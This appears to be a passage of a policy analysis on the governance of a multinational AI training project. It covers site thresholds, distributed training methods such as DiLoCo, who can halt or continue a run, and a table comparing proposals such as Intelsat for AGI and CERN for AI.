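Export bans, missiles and off-switches all work by taking machines away from a project, so their effect depends on how many machines the training can lose. If closing one site stops the training, the project is easy to halt, including for a hostile host. Training that can continue after losing a site protects the project from such a host, but perhaps also from partners who have good reasons to want a pause.

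### Nine sites in nine states

A project might have nine equal sites, each in a different member state and controlled by that state's government. If training needs at least *q* sites to continue, then 10 − *q* governments can halt it by withdrawing their sites. This is the same threshold rule as for votes and keys.

When *q* is 9, any government can halt the project by closing its site. A host that seizes its own site cannot train alone or ignore its partners' objections, since it needs all of their sites. But if each site were down 1% of the time, independently of the others, training would stop for about a month a year. Any member could also obstruct the work, and a hostile host could end the project.

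When *q* is 6, training needs six of the nine governments to continue, so any four can halt it. If one host turns hostile, the project can carry on at the other eight sites, and the host cannot continue training alone. Accidents would stop training for less than a minute a year on average. If only three governments think a run is dangerous, they can slow it down but not halt it. Withdrawing their third of the chips would extend a run of nearly four months to nearly six.

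When *q* is 1, the project can survive an accident or seizure at eight of its nine sites, but halting it takes all nine governments. If eight of them close their sites halfway through a run, the ninth can finish it alone if it has the weights. Work that would have taken the whole project two months would take that host about 17 months, but the other governments would have no guarantee that it would ever stop.

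"Resistance to seizure" therefore covers both keeping a host from continuing alone, which calls for a higher *q*, and keeping a hostile host from ending the project, which calls for a lower one. Raising *q* also makes the project easier to halt, because the project can survive the loss of at most 9 − *q* sites, and losing one more halts it.

For equal sites, *q* = 8 might be a good compromise. Two governments together could halt the work, while one hostile host could neither continue alone nor end the project. Training would lose about 30 hours a year to accidents. Any value of *q* that lets a single government halt training also gives every host the power to end it. Values below 5 are also dangerous because four states could continue with one copy of the model while four others continued with another.

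### When one state has half the compute

Under Forethought's plan, the United States would have half of the compute and each of the other eight founders perhaps 6%. Because the sites would be unequal, their number would matter less than the fraction of the compute that training needs.

If half of the chips are enough to continue training, the United States can go on alone at half speed. A run that would have taken nearly four months would take nearly eight, or nearly six if the allies left halfway through. The eight allies could also continue together. Forethought suggests that other democracies might threaten to build an "Airbus for AGI", named after the European aircraft maker that challenged Boeing. With half of the chips and a usable copy of the model, the allies would already have such a project when the partnership broke up.

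If training needs more than half of the compute, the United States can't continue alone, but it can end the project by withdrawing. No threshold avoids both dangers while one state has half the compute. A threshold above half may also give the allies little power to halt training. If training needed 60% of the compute, seven of the eight allies would have to withdraw to stop a run that the United States supported, though two would be enough if it needed 90%.

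A smaller American share would solve this problem. With 40% of the compute, the United States could neither continue alone nor end the project, provided that training needed more than 40% and no more than 60%. The permanent Intelsat agreement capped any member's votes at 40%, which is some precedent for the number, though not for applying it to datacentres.

### The cost of distance

Developers already spread training among sites because they struggle to get enough electricity in one place. *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters past single data centers* (Shilov, November 2026) reported that the largest clusters were outgrowing single datacentres. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) reported that OpenAI had trained GPT-4.5 and Google had trained Gemini 1.5 across several datacentres, although neither company published the distances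 between them.

*Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, by the research group Epoch AI, describes a much larger run that would use 10 gigawatts of power, split among 23 American sites on a 4,800-kilometre fibre network. Each site would hold a copy of the model and process part of every batch of data, in proportion to its capacity. The sites would then combine their results before starting the next batch. Processing a batch would take about five seconds and combining the results less than a quarter of a second, so distance would add at most 5% to the training time. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the datacentres.

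The nine founding countries in Forethought's proposal are much further apart, from Germany to New Zealand. If a loop through all nine were 50,000 kilometres long, a signal would take a quarter of a second to travel round it, and the overhead would rise to about 9%. Cable capacity is a bigger obstacle than this delay. Epoch AI's design needs links with 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a transatlantic cable, although a smaller model would need less.

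DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training) needs much less network capacity. Each site trains its own copy of the model for perhaps a hundred steps or more. The sites then combine their changes and start again from the result. The copies diverge in the meantime, so some of the work is wasted. Going from one site to eight has about the same effect as cutting compute by a factor of 1.5, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). At that rate, a run of nearly four months would take nearly six.

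*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) models a harder case, in which a developer hides a forbidden run by spreading it among small sites. Each site has no more computing power than 16 H100 chips and communicates over an ordinary internet connection of 100 megabits per second. A run of 10²⁵ operations would need 34 sites, and the hardware would cost about three times as much as a single cluster. Only 37% of the computation would be useful, mostly because averaging so many copies of the model is inefficient. With connections ten times faster, the developer would need 16 sites, and 82% of the computation would be useful. A joint project with nine large sites and good cables should do better than the hidden developer.

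These estimates go well beyond any published training run. According to Rahman, the largest published run using DiLoCo methods is Covenant-72B, which took 4.8 × 10²³ operations, about a two-thousandth of a run of 10²⁷. The experiments behind Rahman's main estimates used up to 16 copies of a model, so nine sites fall within the tested range, but the models were far smaller than frontier models.

*Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (Palanciyan, van Osch and colleagues, 2026) reports training a small model of 0.6 billion parameters on public research supercomputers in the Netherlands, Finland and the United States, up to 7,400 kilometres apart. The model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, was 34.7, compared with 28.2 for the same model trained on one machine. A version trained at two sites took nearly 20 hours, compared with less than six on the single machine. Splitting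 up training probably harms small models more, since the penalty for averaging copies of a model seems to shrink as models grow. Google's results with larger models were much better. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) describes a model with 12 billion parameters that Google trained across four American regions over fairly modest connections. It reports nearly the same benchmark scores for this method (64.1%) as for conventional training (64.4%).

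### How a run carries on without a site

Conventional training comes close to the case where *q* is 9. *Agora* (2026) explains that all the chips advance together, so one slow or failed device stalls the run. A government can therefore stall the run by closing its site, but engineers can restart it from a saved copy without the missing machines if they have prepared to do so.

Engineers have good reasons to prepare for failures. Meta recorded 419 hardware failures in 54 days while training a model on 16,384 chips, a figure Rahman cites. At that rate, a project with a hundred thousand chips would have a failure about every half hour. One remedy Rahman mentions is to combine the copies of the model once results from 90% of them are in, and add the late results to the next round. With one copy at each of nine sites, that rule would still require all nine, because eight are only 89%. Engineers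 might easily lower the threshold to 85% to avoid delays, which would take away each government's power to halt the run alone.

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) makes this threshold an explicit setting. Its method divides the chips into groups called learners, each with a complete copy of the model. A central synchroniser collects changes from the learners, combines them and sends back the result. It waits for a minimum number of learners, *K* (1 by default), and leaves out any that are late or missing. If each site ran one learner, *K* would be the *q* of the nine-site model, at least for combining the copies.

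The team simulated failures in a system of 1.2 million chips, each of which failed about once a year. With eight learners, the system spent 88% of its time on useful work, compared with 58% for conventional training that could drop failed chips. A learner that had dropped out could rejoin by copying the current state from another. The largest models in these experiments had 9 billion parameters.

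Another experiment compared *K* = 8 with *K* = 1 on chips of different speeds. Waiting for all eight learners reduced useful work to 84%. Waiting for only one raised it to 100% but produced a worse model, because the synchroniser often combined too few copies. A short extra wait for late learners restored the model's quality without losing time. An engineer who cared only about performance would therefore choose *K* = 1 with the extra wait and have no technical reason to give eight governments a veto.

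Palanciyan and colleagues treat having zero, one or many active sites as normal. Their software assigns blocks of training data to each site and takes them back if the site disappears. In a run of nearly 24 hours, sites left four times, and the software reassigned 25 of 2,070 blocks without losing or repeating any. In their comparison of training results, the American and Finnish computers dropped out and the Dutch one continued alone. If each computer had belonged to a government voting on a halt, a two-thirds majority would have withdrawn without stopping the training.

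### Who sets q

A joint project with several sites will therefore probably have a low *q* by default. Engineers will want the training to survive faults, and the same software will let it survive a government's withdrawal. A project could set *K* to 6 by policy, but a host that took over could set it back to 1.

A host would also have the weights, because every DiLoCo site holds a complete copy of the model. A split key would protect that copy only if the chips kept the weights hidden from their operators during training.

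Putting the synchroniser in a neutral country would not give the members a way to halt training either. In Google's design the learners never wait for it, so if somebody turned it off, each learner could keep training its own copy, and the project would split into nine runs. Kryś and colleagues worry about losing the ability to shut down training mainly where volunteers pool their computers with nobody in charge. A multinational project would have a central organisation, but if hosts stopped obeying it, the other members could be similarly unable to stop the training.

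The distance between sites may even strengthen a large host's bargaining position. Suppose that spreading a training run across nine sites slows it as much as losing a third of the compute would, which is roughly Epoch AI's figure for eight sites. If the United States kept half of the chips at one site and trained alone, it would avoid that loss and work at about three-quarters of the joint project's speed, instead of the half it would reach if distance didn't slow the project. Faster cables would reduce the joint project's loss, so the host would give up more speed by leaving.

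A host could also add chips from outside the project. Douillard and colleagues tested this by adding learners during a run. Quadrupling the number of learners for part of the training shortened it by 38% without clearly harming the model. The United States has most of the world's AI compute, so it might soon replace the chips its partners withdrew. The same methods would help a project recover from sabotage, and a strike on one of nine equal sites would destroy only a ninth of the project's chips.

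Dividing the model's layers among the nine sites, with no spare copies, would raise *q* to 9. The sites would have to exchange intermediate results constantly, and compressing those results for slow connections makes training less efficient. Under Rahman's conservative assumptions, training keeps about 56% of its efficiency when a model is divided into eight stages.

Intermediate thresholds are harder to achieve this way. For any six sites to have the whole model and any five to lack something, the project would need at least 126 parts, one for each possible group of four sites, with all four holding a copy. Any five sites would then be missing only the part held by the other four. But if the parts were equal in size, those five sites would still have more than 99% of the model, and could probably train a replacement for the rest far more cheaply than starting again.

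A better design would distinguish between a site that fails and a government that refuses to continue. The training software could tolerate the loss of any site, but the chips would run only on expiring licences that six of the nine governments had to renew. A power cut in Japan would then only slow the work, while any four governments could stop it by refusing to renew, even if the host had half the chips. Until the hardware for such licences exists, partners can expect closing their own sites to slow a determined host that has a complete copy of the model, but probably not to stop it.

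### The main proposals compared

Here, continuing alone means training against the other members' wishes, which requires usable weights and enough chips.

| Proposal | Who can halt | Who can continue alone | Guard against the host | What the text leaves unspecified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Somebody inside the facility, or the host | The host of the only site, while its chips and staff last | A neutral location, such as Singapore | Who judges safety, how members vote and what binds the host |
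| CERN for AI (Petropoulos and colleagues) | A minority of governments can block a large new run | The host of the central facility | EU law and expulsion | Who can stop a run already under way |
| Bridge-power partnership (Popa-Fabre and colleagues) | No body named | The host of a core facility | Facilities in member countries, and perhaps better hardware security later | Voting rules and who can order a halt |
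| Intelsat for AGI (Forethought) | The United States by vote; other founders by kill switch | The United States, on half of the compute | Kill switches, split weights and half of the compute abroad | How many leaders must use the switch, and how many sites a run can lose |
| Belfield's partnership | The United States | The United States | Copies of finished models in allied countries, under one option | Whether allies get copies or only access to a central service |
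| Open global investment (Bostrom) | The company or the host government | The host, after a takeover | Claims and political pressure from foreign shareholders | How foreign governments could obtain a halt |
| Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy | About 30% of member states | A host that defeats the off-switch, unless others attack | A remote off-switch, then sabotage or force | How a shutdown ends |
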